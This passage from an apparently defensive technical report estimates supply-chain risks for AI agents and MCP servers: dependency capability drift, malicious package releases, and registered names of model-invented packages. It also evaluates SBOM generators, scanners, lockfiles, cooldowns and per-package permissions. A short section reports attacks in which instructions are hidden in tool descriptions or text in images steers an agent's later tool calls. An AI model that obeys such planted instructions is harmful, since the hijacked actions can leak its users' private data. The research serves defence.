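Other studies of MCP servers have similar gaps. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the latest versions of the servers it covers modify 32.5% of the original tools and deprecate another 22.1%, but a modification may be only a reworded description. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a registry's descriptions for 89 days but notes that nobody has measured how often the live tools need rechecking.

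*Preflight* (2026) describes a method that runs two versions of a package through the functions a particular application uses, records the capabilities observed in each run, and subtracts the old set from the new one. Repeating this for every update in a group of real agents would give an estimate of how often updates add capabilities, although it would miss any that the runs didn't trigger.

### Ordinary updates that add a capability

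If each update adds a capability with probability p, the chance that n updates all add nothing is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one addition is therefore:

chance of drift = 1 − (1 − p)^n

McClintock and Dethridge put the probability that a Go package update adds a new capability below 2%. At 2%, the chance that an agent inherits at least one such capability is about 55% after 40 updates and 87% after 100.

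The number of automatic updates a project receives depends mostly on the size of its dependency graph. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated installations of 20,000 JavaScript projects at five dates over a year without changing the projects' specifications. The median number of automatic updates was 3, but the mean was 30 because a minority of projects received very many. One of the five dates was the starting date, before any updates had happened, so these figures probably represent about six months. Ferreira and colleagues resolved dependencies for every day of 2018 and counted an average of 66 updates per project over the year.

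The result also depends heavily on what counts as a capability.

| Source of p | p | 3 updates | 40 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues, four broad npm permissions | 0.5% | 2% | 19% | 42% |
| McClintock and Dethridge, Go capabilities | 2% (ceiling) | 6% | 55% | 87% |
| *You Can Run But You Can't Hide*, individual npm features, patch updates only | 14.7% | 38% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

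The last row counts each built-in module or global object that a package starts to use, including harmless ones. The underlying study of the 1,000 npm packages with the most dependents found much higher rates for larger updates, about 40% for minor versions and 62.5% for major ones. By that definition, almost every agent inherits an unreviewed capability within months, but most of the changes would not interest a safety tester.

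The 55% figure probably overstates how often an agent as a whole gains a new capability, partly because its dependency closure often has the capability already. In the Java packages that Rahman and colleagues studied, including dependencies raised the count of calls to file functions from about 13,000 to 69,000. If compression starts reading files in a closure where image-decoder already does, the combined set of capabilities stays the same. Suppose only one addition in five is new to the whole closure. Then p falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance after 40 updates falls from 55% to 15%. The one-in-five share is illustrative, since no study gives the real one. The reduction is smaller if reviewers approved capabilities separately for each tool, because one tool can then gain a capability that only another tool had.

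Updates also aren't independent, although the formula assumes they are. Capslock's results include what a package reaches through its dependencies, so one new operation in platform-helper could count again when compression, image-decoder and pdf-reader release their own updates. The 84 changes that the labeller flagged in the MCP server data were also clustered. They affected only 20 of the 228 third-party release pairs, because one release often changed many tools at once. If the changes had been spread at random, they would have affected about 70 pairs.

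Finally, the 2% figure is for Go, while most MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python. The closest figure for npm, from 2018, is about a quarter as high, and none of these studies gives a rate for Python.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Capslock's categories are broad, so a package that already reads files can begin deleting them without Capslock reporting a new capability. The formula also counts only capabilities added after the review, so it leaves out any that were already in the dependency closure and that the reviewers missed. If the reviewers read only the tool descriptions, these missed capabilities may well outnumber the ones that later updates add.

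### Malicious releases

The LiteLLM attack had an exposure window of 2 hours and 32 minutes. Suppose an agent depends on a package that suffers one such attack, and the agent's package manager does a fresh resolution at a random time that day. The chance that this happens during the attack is 152 minutes divided by 1,440, or about 10.6%. For k fresh resolutions at independent random times, the formula is:

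chance of installing the malicious release = 1 − (1 − w ÷ 24)^k

Here w is the length of the window in hours. Ten resolutions give a chance of about 67%. With a lockfile from before the attack, the chance is zero.

The formula assumes that the package's version range accepts the bad release and that each start contacts the registry, so starting a server from uvx's stored copy doesn't count. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest release. For an installation chosen at random, including those with fixed versions, the 10.6% therefore falls to about 5%.

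The 67% estimate is also based on random start times, but real agents don't start at random. If ten starts are spaced evenly through the day, they are 144 minutes apart, so at least one always falls within a 152-minute window and the chance is 100%. If all ten happen within the same few minutes, the chance is only slightly higher than for a single start.

All of these figures apply to a day when an attack is known to have happened. Estimating the risk over a year also requires the rate of attacks, and the best available source is the census of npm malware advisories in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). The census counts 1,654 established packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026, or about 470 a year. A package is considered established if at least three of its harmless versions were more than 30 days old when the attack began.

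npm has about 4.2 million package names, according to Churilov. If attackers chose among them at random, each package would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of compromise in a year. He and colleagues found a median of 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in GitHub projects that use npm, not counting development dependencies. For an agent with about 160 packages, the chance that attackers compromise at least one of them in a year is therefore about 1.8%.

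The agent must also fetch the release while it is available. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. An agent that resolves its dependencies afresh once a day, at a random time, has about a 13% chance of doing so within such a window. Multiplying 1.8% by 13% gives a chance of about 0.2% a year, or 1 in 430.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption that attackers choose packages at random. He and colleagues make the same assumption, arguing that attackers are opportunistic and that earlier research found no clear pattern in their targets. But many of the 4.2 million names belong to packages with too few versions to count as established. If only one name in ten belongs to an established package, the yearly chance rises tenfold, to about 2%. Attackers may also prefer popular packages, which are more likely to be in an agent's closure.

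The 1,654 packages are clustered in only 33 incidents, because a single campaign can spread through hundreds of packages in a few days. An agent may therefore avoid almost all of the attacked packages or depend on several from the same campaign. The opposite extreme from random choice is an agent that depends on one compromised package in every incident. At about nine incidents a year, such an agent would have about a 73% chance of installing at least one malicious release if it did one fresh resolution a day. Real agents fall between 0.2% and 73%, and most are probably far from the upper end, but the census can't show where.

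The 3.1 hours may also be too short, because it is a median and a few of the reconstructed releases lasted more than a day, up to 2.5 days. An agent that resolves its dependencies every day would be certain to fetch any of those longer-lived releases that its version ranges allowed. The census also misses attacks that never led to an advisory. For these reasons, 0.2% is more likely to be too low than too high.

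### Invented names that someone has registered

The third estimate multiplies how often a model invents a package name by how often someone registers such a name:

answers that name a later-registered package = share of answers with an invented name × share of invented names registered

In Churilov's study of five models, 2.15 to 3.39% of answers contained an invented package name. People registered 25 of the 2,282 distinct names, or 1.1%, within about six months. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 2.4 to 3.7 answers per 10,000 that contain an invented name someone later registered.

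Only one of the 25 registered packages is known to have contained malware, so this figure isn't a rate of attacks. Counting only that package gives about 1 in 100,000 answers.

The calculation also treats every invented name as equally common. The 1.1% is a share of distinct names, but the risk depends on how often models mention the registered ones. The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the names but 42% of the mentions. Models mentioned each of these names 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two times for the others.

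An attacker who registered only common names would therefore reach many more users than the estimate implies. This doesn't seem to have happened so far, since only one of the 25 registered names is among the 104. If each registered name was about as common as the others in its group, the 25 names would account for about 66 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 1.0%, which is close to the 1.1% in the formula.

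The names were unregistered when the models produced them, so a user would be at risk only if a model invented the same name again later. More people may also register invented names over time, which would raise the 1.1%.

The estimate could be too high for a working agent, because many agents can check a registry, which the models in the study could not, and because naming a package doesn't install it. It could also be too low, since an agent may produce hundreds of answers in the time it takes a person to ask for one. At a rate of 3 per 10,000, an agent that writes 1,000 pieces of code has about a 26% chance of naming at least one such package, if its answers are independent. They probably aren't, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar tasks.

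### Three agents compared

Suppose three agents use the same JavaScript MCP server, which has about 160 packages and receives 66 dependency updates a year. The first, the locked agent, runs from a container image that nobody has rebuilt since the review. The second, the restarting agent, starts each day with an empty disk and reinstalls the server with version ranges. The third, the free installer, does the same but has a shell and can install any package.

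| | Locked agent | Restarting agent | Free installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one added capability in a year | 0% | 30% (npm rate) to 74% (Go ceiling) | The same for the server; no baseline for other packages |
| Malicious release on the day of a LiteLLM-length attack on one of its packages | 0% | 10.6% | 10.6% for each fresh installation of that package |
| Malicious release in a year, if attackers choose at random | 0% | About 0.2% | 0.2% or more |
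| Answers naming an invented package that someone has registered | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2 to 4 per 10,000 |

The zeros for the locked agent hold only if the image was clean when built, and only until someone rebuilds it. A rebuild after a year brings in all 66 updates at once, and the 30 to 74% estimate applies to that one rebuild. A single rebuild is still easier to manage than daily changes because a reviewer can compare the old and new images and test the new one before anyone uses it.

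Locking an image also doesn't stop things outside it from changing. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to 16 MCP servers for 77 days. Seven tools gave different responses over that time, even though every recorded server version stayed the same. Two of them report the weather forecast and air quality, so new answers are normal. In a separate case, someone renamed a folder on the computer that ran the test, which changed the list of folders that a file server reported it could access. Neither kind of change involves a new package, so a lockfile wouldn't show it.

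Fixing only the versions of direct dependencies slightly reduces the restarting agent's chance of drift. When He and colleagues simulated this for their 20,000 projects, the mean number of automatic updates fell only from 30 to 25, because the transitive dependencies still had version ranges. With p at 2%, that lowers the chance of drift in the formula from 45% to 40%.

When an agent restarts, its user may not be told that its tools have changed either. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that connect to or scan MCP servers, and could determine how six respond when an approved tool starts accepting new inputs. None of the six asks the user to approve the tool again. The code editor VS Code, for example, ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid after the change.

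The drift formula misses most of the free installer's risk because it covers only updates to packages that were present at the review, while a new package brings all of its capabilities at once. In the Go data, 9% of packages have a transitive dependency that can start other programs. If an agent installed five Go packages at random, the chance that at least one had such a dependency would be about 38%, even without any updates.

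Reviewers can't easily prepare by approving a few likely packages in advance. In the pull requests that Twist and Zhang studied, coding agents made 2,128 dependency additions, choosing 1,119 different packages. The agents set some version constraint for 75% of the additions, but a version range can still accept new releases.

### Why the estimates don't add up to one number

The estimates for drift, compromise and invented names can't be combined directly because they use different units. Drift is a chance per number of updates, compromise is a chance per start or per year, and invented names are a rate per answer. Converting all three to a year of one agent's work would require assuming how many updates, starts and answers that agent has. Even then, the probabilities should not be added, since the 55% chance of drift after 40 updates and the 67% chance of a malicious release after ten starts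 already total 122%. If the events are independent, the formula for the chance that at least one of them happens would give the correct result.

Drift and compromise also overlap. A malicious release is an update that often adds a capability, so a combined figure could count the same release twice. The two aren't independent either, because an agent that contacts the registry more often has more chances of both.

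The three differ even more in their consequences than in their units. Most new capabilities that arrive through drift are harmless, such as a package that starts writing a log file. A malicious release can steal every key on the machine within seconds. An invented package name that has since been registered may belong to an attacker, a researcher who reserved it, or someone who chose it by chance for a real project. Drift would make up most of any combined total, so a team trying to lower its score would work on the least dangerous of the three.

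Testers can replace many of the borrowed inputs with figures from their own records. They can count updates by comparing two lockfiles from different months, and use an agent's start-up logs to find how often it resolves dependencies afresh. If they also analyze the capabilities of the packages in both lockfiles, they can identify which capabilities were added and do not need the first formula for that period. The yearly attack rate is harder to replace because a single organization will see too few attacks to measure it.

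## What dependency inventories catch and miss

To replace other people's estimates with their own records, testers need to know which packages an agent has. The usual record is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Most SBOMs use the CycloneDX or SPDX format. According to *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs mandatory for software products from December 2027.

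Developers usually make an SBOM with a program called a generator. Two generators can produce very different lists for the same project, partly because they read different files.

### Where an inventory comes from

The US and German cybersecurity agencies distinguish six types of SBOM by the stage at which each is made: design, source, build, analyzed, deployed and runtime. A design SBOM describes software that doesn't exist yet. The others rely on evidence from a project's files, its build process, a finished product or a running program.

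| Made from | What it can list | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency specification, also called a manifest | Direct dependencies, often with version ranges | Transitive dependencies and exact versions |
| Lockfile | Exact versions of everything the package manager chose | Copied code, system libraries and software installed another way |
| Installed files | Packages on the machine, including unused ones | Libraries bundled inside other packages |
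| Built image | Packages and system software in the image | Software added by hand, and anything downloaded later |
| Running process | Packages the program has loaded | Packages it hasn't loaded yet, and scripts that have already finished |

In the earlier report-tool example, a generator that reads only the specification would list http-client and pdf-reader. A generator that also reads a lockfile would list the five transitive dependencies too.

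A lockfile records packages, but a package can contain other software. The Python package Pillow, which processes images, includes copies of system libraries such as libpng and xz-utils. Alpha-Omega (2025), an open-source security project, installed Pillow and ran two common scanners, OSV-Scanner and Syft. Both listed the Python packages but none of the libraries inside Pillow.

Scans of installed files can also list too many packages. If several programs share one set of packages, generators often list the whole set, even packages the program under review doesn't use, according to *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024).

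Container images often include software installed without a package manager. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 public images, 51% of which contained at least one manually installed package. Prominent SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations.

A generator can also monitor a build as it runs. Sahay (2026) tested one such generator, SBOMit, on 98 projects. SBOMit recorded build inputs that methods based only on files had missed, but it made the median build 12.4% slower.

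None of these sources shows which packages run on someone else's computer. A CycloneDX SBOM can name a remote MCP server in its section for outside services, but only the server's operator can list the server's packages.

Making an inventory can be risky because some generators run package code. When a JavaScript project has no lockfile, the generator cdxgen tries to install the project to identify its dependencies. Another generator, ORT, can run a Python package's setup.py file, which ORT's documentation warns is a potential security risk. A generator that installed a project during the axios attack could have started the malware, unless it blocked installation scripts.

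### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score a generator by comparing its list with a correct one. Precision is the share of the generator's entries that are correct. Recall is the share of the real components that it found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a generator lists six packages for report-tool. Five are among the seven that report-tool installs, and the sixth is a testing program that only report-tool's developer uses. Precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, and recall is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. F1 is about 0.77.

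F1 weights extra and missing entries equally, but missing entries matter more to a reviewer looking for unreviewed capabilities. An extra entry takes a little time to check, while a missing one may be the only package that can start processes. F1 also treats all packages alike, so the generator would score 0.77 whether it missed platform-helper, which might run other programs, or url-parser, which only handles text.

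### How far generators disagree

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) ran six inventory generators on 3,287 popular projects. It measured agreement between each pair of generators as the number of matching packages divided by the length of the longer list. Agreement averaged 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python. It varied widely between pairs, and the best pair reached 64% on Java.

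These averages reflect differences in format as well as real omissions. SPDX lists the project itself alongside its dependencies and CycloneDX doesn't, which lowers the score for projects with few packages. The generators were from October 2024. When the researchers repeated the test a year later, a new version's list matched the old version's by only about half on average, so upgrading the generator can make it look as if the software has changed.

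To find the causes, Prado and colleagues tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, comparing the output with newly generated lockfiles, which they treated as correct. The percentages below are recall.

| Generator | JavaScript with lockfiles | Rust with lockfiles | Without lockfiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Nearly complete for JavaScript if installation succeeds; 3.2% for Rust |
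| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty list |

The JavaScript figures are low mainly because Syft and Trivy often leave out development dependencies. In one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needs and none of the 4,930 that only its developers need. Installing an MCP server doesn't install its development dependencies, so leaving them out is usually correct for a deployed agent.

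Development tools can still matter. The LiteLLM attack began with a compromised copy of Trivy, a development tool that is also one of the generators tested here.

Other differences were mistakes. Trivy sometimes removed a development package but kept that package's dependencies. The tested version of cdxgen ignored lockfiles in any folder named "examples".

The same package can also appear under different names. One project used the name react-dom for a package whose real name is @hot-loader/react-dom. Syft listed the package under its real name, but cdxgen and Trivy listed it as react-dom, so someone searching their inventories for the real name would not have found it.

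The empty lists may be the most dangerous result for a reviewer, because Syft and Trivy gave no error or warning. An automated test that checks only that an SBOM exists would accept one with no components. This situation isn't rare, because libraries often leave lockfiles out of their public repositories.

### When a lockfile settles the disagreement

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, argue that researchers have often blamed SBOM generators for errors caused by poor input. They ran two generators, Syft and Trivy, on lockfiles from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The two tools produced identical dependency lists once naming differences in Ruby were removed, and every list matched its lockfile.

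This shows that the generators could read those lockfiles, but not that the lockfiles listed everything the software used. The agreement also depends on the generator's version. Prado and colleagues found that a later release of Trivy missed about 16% of packages in Rust lockfiles.

Making a lockfile for an existing project can be difficult. Zhou and colleagues succeeded for 532 of 552 Rust projects that lacked one, but for only 42 of 220 Python projects. For Python they used only Poetry, so a reviewer who tried other package managers would probably do better.

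Dependency inventories can be incomplete for Python projects without a lockfile. By default, Syft and Trivy list a package from a Python requirements file only if the file gives its exact version. In a hand-checked sample of 100 Python projects, *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* found that 74% of the dependencies had no explicit version, so the tools could omit most of a typical project's dependencies.

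Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) observed that default in a test reported in *Poking Around in the Dark*. They wrote two small packages and added them in different ways to programs in six languages, so they knew exactly what each program contained. They then ran five generators on the programs with default settings.

The generators found most dependencies that came through a package manager. None detected calls to libc, a basic system library, or code that the researchers had copied directly into a program. All five found a Go plugin that a program loaded while running, but only cdxgen and Syft found a similar Java plugin. Reichmann and colleagues attribute the success with Go to its dependency files, which are required to build a program.

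The test covered only direct components, so it doesn't measure how well the generators follow long dependency chains. It does show that a list can match a lockfile perfectly and still omit code that runs.

### Inventories from running programs

A run-time inventory lists the packages that a program has loaded. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) describes how to make one with a tracer. The tracer records every system call that the program, or any process it starts, makes to open a file or start a process. Comparing the inventory with the project's specification reveals packages that are listed there but never loaded.

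The tracer can't record a package that loads only under conditions the run didn't create. The study assumes that such packages are rare. This assumption may be less safe for an agent's tools, because users send them many kinds of input. For example, a test without pictures could leave image-decoder out of the inventory.

Tracing also has to start before the program does. *What You See Is Not What You Execute* (Ali, Case and Ahmed, 2026) avoids this requirement by making the inventory from a copy of the computer's memory. Investigators can use this method after an attack, even if nobody was monitoring the machine.

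*Post-Incident Runtime SBOM Generation from Python Memory* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes software that generates an SBOM from Python's memory. The software reads Python's register of loaded modules, then searches other parts of memory for modules that an attacker may have removed from the register. It groups the modules into packages and works out their versions from values in memory.

Ali and colleagues tested the method on 51 Python applications. It identified the loaded packages with 100% accuracy, including those that existing SBOM tools had missed. The method also analyzes which functions an application calls. Six of the applications depended on a vulnerable version of the tornado package, but only one, Streamlit, called the vulnerable functions.

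However, this method only works if someone copies the memory before it is lost. The engineer whose laptop froze during the LiteLLM attack restarted it before investigating, which would have erased that evidence.

A complete list of loaded packages can also omit malware. In the axios attack, the malicious script finished during installation, so an inventory of a running MCP server would have listed axios but not the added dependency, plain-crypto-js. A lockfile from the same installation would have listed both.

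A reviewer therefore needs both the lockfile, which lists what arrived through the package manager, and the run-time inventory, which can reveal code that arrived some other way.

### Testing generators on agent skills

Skills are harder to inventory than ordinary projects because their dependencies may appear only in written instructions. To measure the difficulty, Jia and colleagues built a benchmark from 500 skill documents. Two researchers independently read each document and recorded every package, skill and service it required. They agreed on 1,581 dependencies and had to discuss 11 others. The final list contained 436 packages, 708 skills and 442 services.

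Jia and colleagues then compared five SBOM generators, a language model and their own program, SkillDepAnalyzer. These are the results for packages alone.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Syft | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ORT | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| ScanCode | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
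| SkillDepAnalyzer | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

By these rates, Microsoft's generator found about 244 of the 436 packages and listed about 160 wrong ones. SkillDepAnalyzer found about 423 and listed about 50 wrong ones.

The five generators normally read specifications and lockfiles. They weren't designed to scan skills, and they can't identify dependencies on other skills or services. Their scores measure how well ordinary package scanners work on skills, not how well they do their intended work.

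The language model could read the instructions but had only a fixed prompt. It listed related packages that a skill didn't need and missed skills referenced only by a file path. SkillDepAnalyzer had an advantage because it could also check package names against a registry. An agent with the same access might do better than the model did.

The same researchers built SkillDepAnalyzer and the benchmark it won, and they wrote the rules for what counts as a dependency. The program may fit those rules better than it would fit another team's, so an independent benchmark would be a stronger test. The sample also doesn't represent skills in general, because the researchers deliberately included skills with each kind of dependency.

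Jia and colleagues also tested whether SkillDepAnalyzer could follow chains of skills. On 100 longer graphs, most of them three levels deep, its recall was 0.93 and its precision was 0.98. No other tool in the comparison supported this. The result concerns links between skills, so it doesn't show that SkillDepAnalyzer finds every package at the end of a chain.

### Recording what a tool can affect

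Even a perfect list of packages and skills wouldn't describe what an agent's tools are for. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes an inventory called the Semantic MCP-BOM, which records what a tool is allowed to affect as well as which component is installed.

Suppose an MCP server has one tool that reads email and another that sends it. An ordinary SBOM might list the server, its version and its packages. The Semantic MCP-BOM would also record that private data enters through the first tool and can leave through the second. It would mark the recipient's address as a high-risk input and record whether the server checks addresses against an approved list and logs what it sends.

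Hao and Tan used these records to look for four common mistakes without running the server: instructions hidden in tool descriptions, unrestricted inputs, missing logs and missing checks on dangerous inputs. Their detection method had an F1 score of 0.727. After they improved the test servers, the number of problems in the records fell from 27 to 16.

Two other problems appeared only when an agent used the tools. In one, the agent passes private data from one tool to another. In the other, text inside an image influences a later tool call. So Hao and Tan added a record of the agent's tool calls. The record matters because attacks through images succeeded in 38.7% of the relevant test runs, more often than the other types of attack they tried.

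The Semantic MCP-BOM would give reviewers a better version of R in the earlier formula, the set of capabilities they have considered, but it doesn't supply C(p), the capabilities of each package. If a new release of platform-helper started running other programs, the entry for the email server's tools would stay the same.

### Four separate questions about a package

A reviewer may want to know whether a component is in the inventory, whether it has a known vulnerability, whether it is malicious and what it can do. Each question needs different evidence. At 01:00 UTC on March 31, 2026, the malicious axios release had been available for 39 minutes, and nobody is known to have raised an alarm yet. At that point, the answers for the release would have been as follows.

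| Question | Where to look | Answer at 01:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it listed? | An inventory | Yes, if the inventory was up to date |
| Is it known to be vulnerable? | A database of published flaws | No, because nobody had reported the attack |
| Is it malicious? | A malware scan or a review of the code | Yes, but this wasn't yet public |
| What can it do? | A capability analysis, such as Capslock's for Go | Download and run a program through its new dependency |

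An accurate inventory could therefore have listed axios 1.14.1 and plain-crypto-js without a warning about either. Comparing it with the previous day's inventory would have revealed the new dependency, but harmless updates add dependencies too, so someone would still have had to examine the package.

The inventory is much more useful after a compromised package is reported. A company could search its records for axios 1.14.1, axios 0.30.4 and plain-crypto-js, then isolate the affected machines and replace their credentials. Without an inventory, it would have to inspect every machine, agent and build system that might use JavaScript.

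A search of skills' own files would have missed nearly all the skills that depend on axios, because most do so only through other packages. A scan of installed files could have recorded false details, because the malware replaced its own specification with a clean copy. An inventory saved at installation would have been more reliable.

An inventory's usefulness also depends on which fields it records. When Prado and colleagues examined SBOMs for JavaScript projects, cdxgen included a checksum for 98% of packages, while Syft and Trivy included none. None of the three tools recorded a supplier for any package, so these SBOMs would not have shown the change of publisher that could have warned people about axios.

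### Known flaws and unused code

A vulnerability scanner compares the names and versions in an SBOM with a database of known flaws. It can give many false alarms even when the SBOM is accurate. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 reported vulnerabilities in 16 projects by hand and confirmed only nine, so 92% were false alarms.

The false alarms occurred mainly because the projects didn't call the vulnerable code. Zhou and colleagues report that analyzing function calls can remove about 62% of them. But this analysis is difficult to automate because many vulnerability databases don't name the affected functions. The sample of 16 projects is too small to give a general rate.

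Filtering out packages whose functions a project never calls could hide malicious packages, which can run without being called. This filter would have excluded plain-crypto-js.

### How quickly malware scanners raise an alarm

Malware scanners examine code and package metadata for signs of an attack, so they can flag a release before it appears in any database. In the attacks described earlier, a scanner flagged the agent-framework malware within 22 minutes, while the first report of the LiteLLM malware took more than an hour.

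Faster detection helps only if something acts on it. An agent that does one fresh dependency resolution at a random time of day has about a 10.6% chance of doing so during the 152 minutes of the LiteLLM attack. If the agent's package manager blocked the release as soon as the scanner flagged it, the period would shrink to 22 minutes and the chance to about 1.5%.

Scanners also make mistakes. Nearly half the alerts from the scanner in *One Detector Fits All* were false, which gives a precision of about 0.55. Nobody can calculate its recall the same way, because the number of malicious packages it missed is unknown.

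The detection times have a similar gap because they come only from attacks that someone eventually noticed. The average would be far longer if it included packages that went unnoticed for years, such as the one that stole Amazon cloud credentials.

Skills are also harder to scan because a harmful instruction can look like an ordinary setup step. The instruction may also be in a file that the skill reaches only through other files, as in the Paperclip campaign.

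## Limiting what dependencies can do

Inventories and scanners miss some packages and some attacks, so operators also need to limit which releases an agent installs and what the code can do once it runs. Lockfiles, waiting periods and bans on installation scripts take effect during installation. The table shows how they would have affected the attacks described earlier, assuming the operator had set them up beforehand and every installation obeyed them.

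| Attack | Lockfile from before the attack | Seven-day waiting period | No installation scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| axios | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Nx | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| MemOS | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| agent-framework | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | Stops it, if the lockfile covers skills | Only delays it, because the skills stayed online for three weeks | No effect on the malicious setup guide |

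### Lockfiles

A lockfile protects only the installations that use it, so an MCP server developer's lockfile doesn't cover users who start the server with uvx or npx. To pin the dependency versions, these users have to install the server separately with their own lockfile or run it from a container image.

Checksums matter because a version number doesn't always identify the same code. A release on PyPI can contain several files, and publishers used to be able to add new files to old releases. Someone with a stolen key might have used this ability to poison a version that people had pinned for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to Willison (2026). A checksum also protects newer releases. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends pip's `--require-hashes` option, which makes an installation fail if a file doesn't match its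 recorded checksum.

The main drawback of a lockfile is that old flaws stay in place until someone updates it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security releases. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of using Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing updates, and 10.4 days for projects that had set Dependabot to propose every new version. More careful teams may be more likely to use Dependabot, so it may not account for the whole difference. Projects that update this quickly are also more likely to receive a malicious release before anyone removes it.

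### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a package manager ignore releases younger than a set age. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package managers need to cool down* that the main JavaScript and Python package managers now offer one. The package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm, has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm's waiting period is off by default, according to Robert.

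Waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious npm releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. One day might not have been enough for the MemOS plugin, whose malicious versions may have stayed on npm for up to five days.

daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, an informal survey of 21 well-known incidents, gives a lower success rate. It estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of them. The survey includes attacks that went unnoticed for months, such as the one on the software company SolarWinds, and a week's wait does little against those.

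Waiting also delays security fixes. Dependabot now waits three days by default but exempts security updates, according to Nesbitt. However, it recognizes a security update only after someone publishes an advisory about the flaw, so it delays any fix released before the advisory. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* adds that waiting doesn't protect against accidental flaws in packages that are already old enough to install.

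For a waiting period to work, someone else also has to find the malware before it ends. Willison describes waiting periods as perhaps the best current defense, but says they rely on the hope that this will happen. The agent-framework attack gives that hope some support, because a scanner flagged the malware after 22 minutes. The LiteLLM attack is less reassuring, because one of the people who discovered it was an engineer whose computer froze after installing the release. If everyone had waited a week, discovery would have depended more on scanners.

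The setting also has to be in the right place and correctly named. Dependabot's waiting period applies only to the updates it proposes, so it doesn't delay an MCP server that uvx downloads at startup. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found a project whose four-day wait had no effect because its configuration file misnamed the setting.

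### Blocking installation scripts

Gooding (2026) reports in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that almost every worm and credential stealer that reached npm between late 2025 and July 2026 ran during installation. Version 12 turns install scripts off by default, which would have stopped most of them, probably including the Cline update that installed OpenClaw.

Blocking installation scripts doesn't stop malware that runs later, as in the LiteLLM, MemOS and agent-framework attacks. Attackers poisoned the MemOS plugin two months after version 12 came out. One attack doesn't show that attackers are changing their methods in response, but they can easily move malicious code from an installation script to a package's ordinary code.

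Some legitimate packages need installation scripts to compile a component or download a program, and Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* warns that blocking scripts can break them. Developers then have to decide which packages to allow to run scripts, and anyone who approves them all to fix a broken installation loses the protection.

### Permissions for each package

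Amusuo and colleagues designed ZTD-Java to limit what packages can do after installation. The system adds checks to the parts of Java's core library that read and write files, open network connections and start programs. Each check examines the call stack, the list of function calls that have not yet finished, to determine which packages led to the request.

The operator first runs the application's tests while ZTD-Java records which files, addresses and commands each package uses. Suppose report-tool were written in Java and platform-helper ran a command to identify the processor. ZTD-Java would give platform-helper permission to run that command directly. It would give compression, image-decoder and pdf-reader transitive permission, which lets them run the command only through another package.

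ZTD-Java then enforces these policies during normal use, allowing an operation only if every package on the call stack has permission. If http-client called platform-helper to run the same command, ZTD-Java would block it because http-client has no such permission. This prevents a malicious package from using another package's permissions. Operators worried about interruptions can choose to receive alerts instead of blocking the operation.

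Amusuo and colleagues recreated 15 known vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, in small test applications, and ZTD-Java blocked the attacks on all of them. They also added nine of the vulnerabilities to real applications and generated policies from the applications' ordinary workloads. The policies blocked the attack in all 34 combinations of vulnerability and application.

The slowdown was small. Reading a file took about three times as long, but the largest increase in total running time across 16 applications was 2.9%. Java's older security manager, which checks permissions more often, increased the running time of the application with that 2.9% increase by about 200%. The policies were also short. In the median application, five packages needed a policy, with about two permissions each.

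These tests used accidental vulnerabilities, and a malicious release may be harder to stop. LiteLLM needs network access to contact model providers, but a policy that let it contact any address would also let malware send out stolen keys. A policy that allowed only the providers' addresses could block this. The operator also has to generate the policies from clean packages, because ZTD-Java would record a malicious package's behavior as normal.

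ZTD-Java may also block legitimate operations that the tests never triggered. For example, if no test opened a document in an old format, ZTD-Java would block the document reader's converter the first time a user needed it. Code written in another language, such as C, can bypass the checks. The prototype supports only Java, which few MCP servers use.

### A resolver that rejects excessive capabilities

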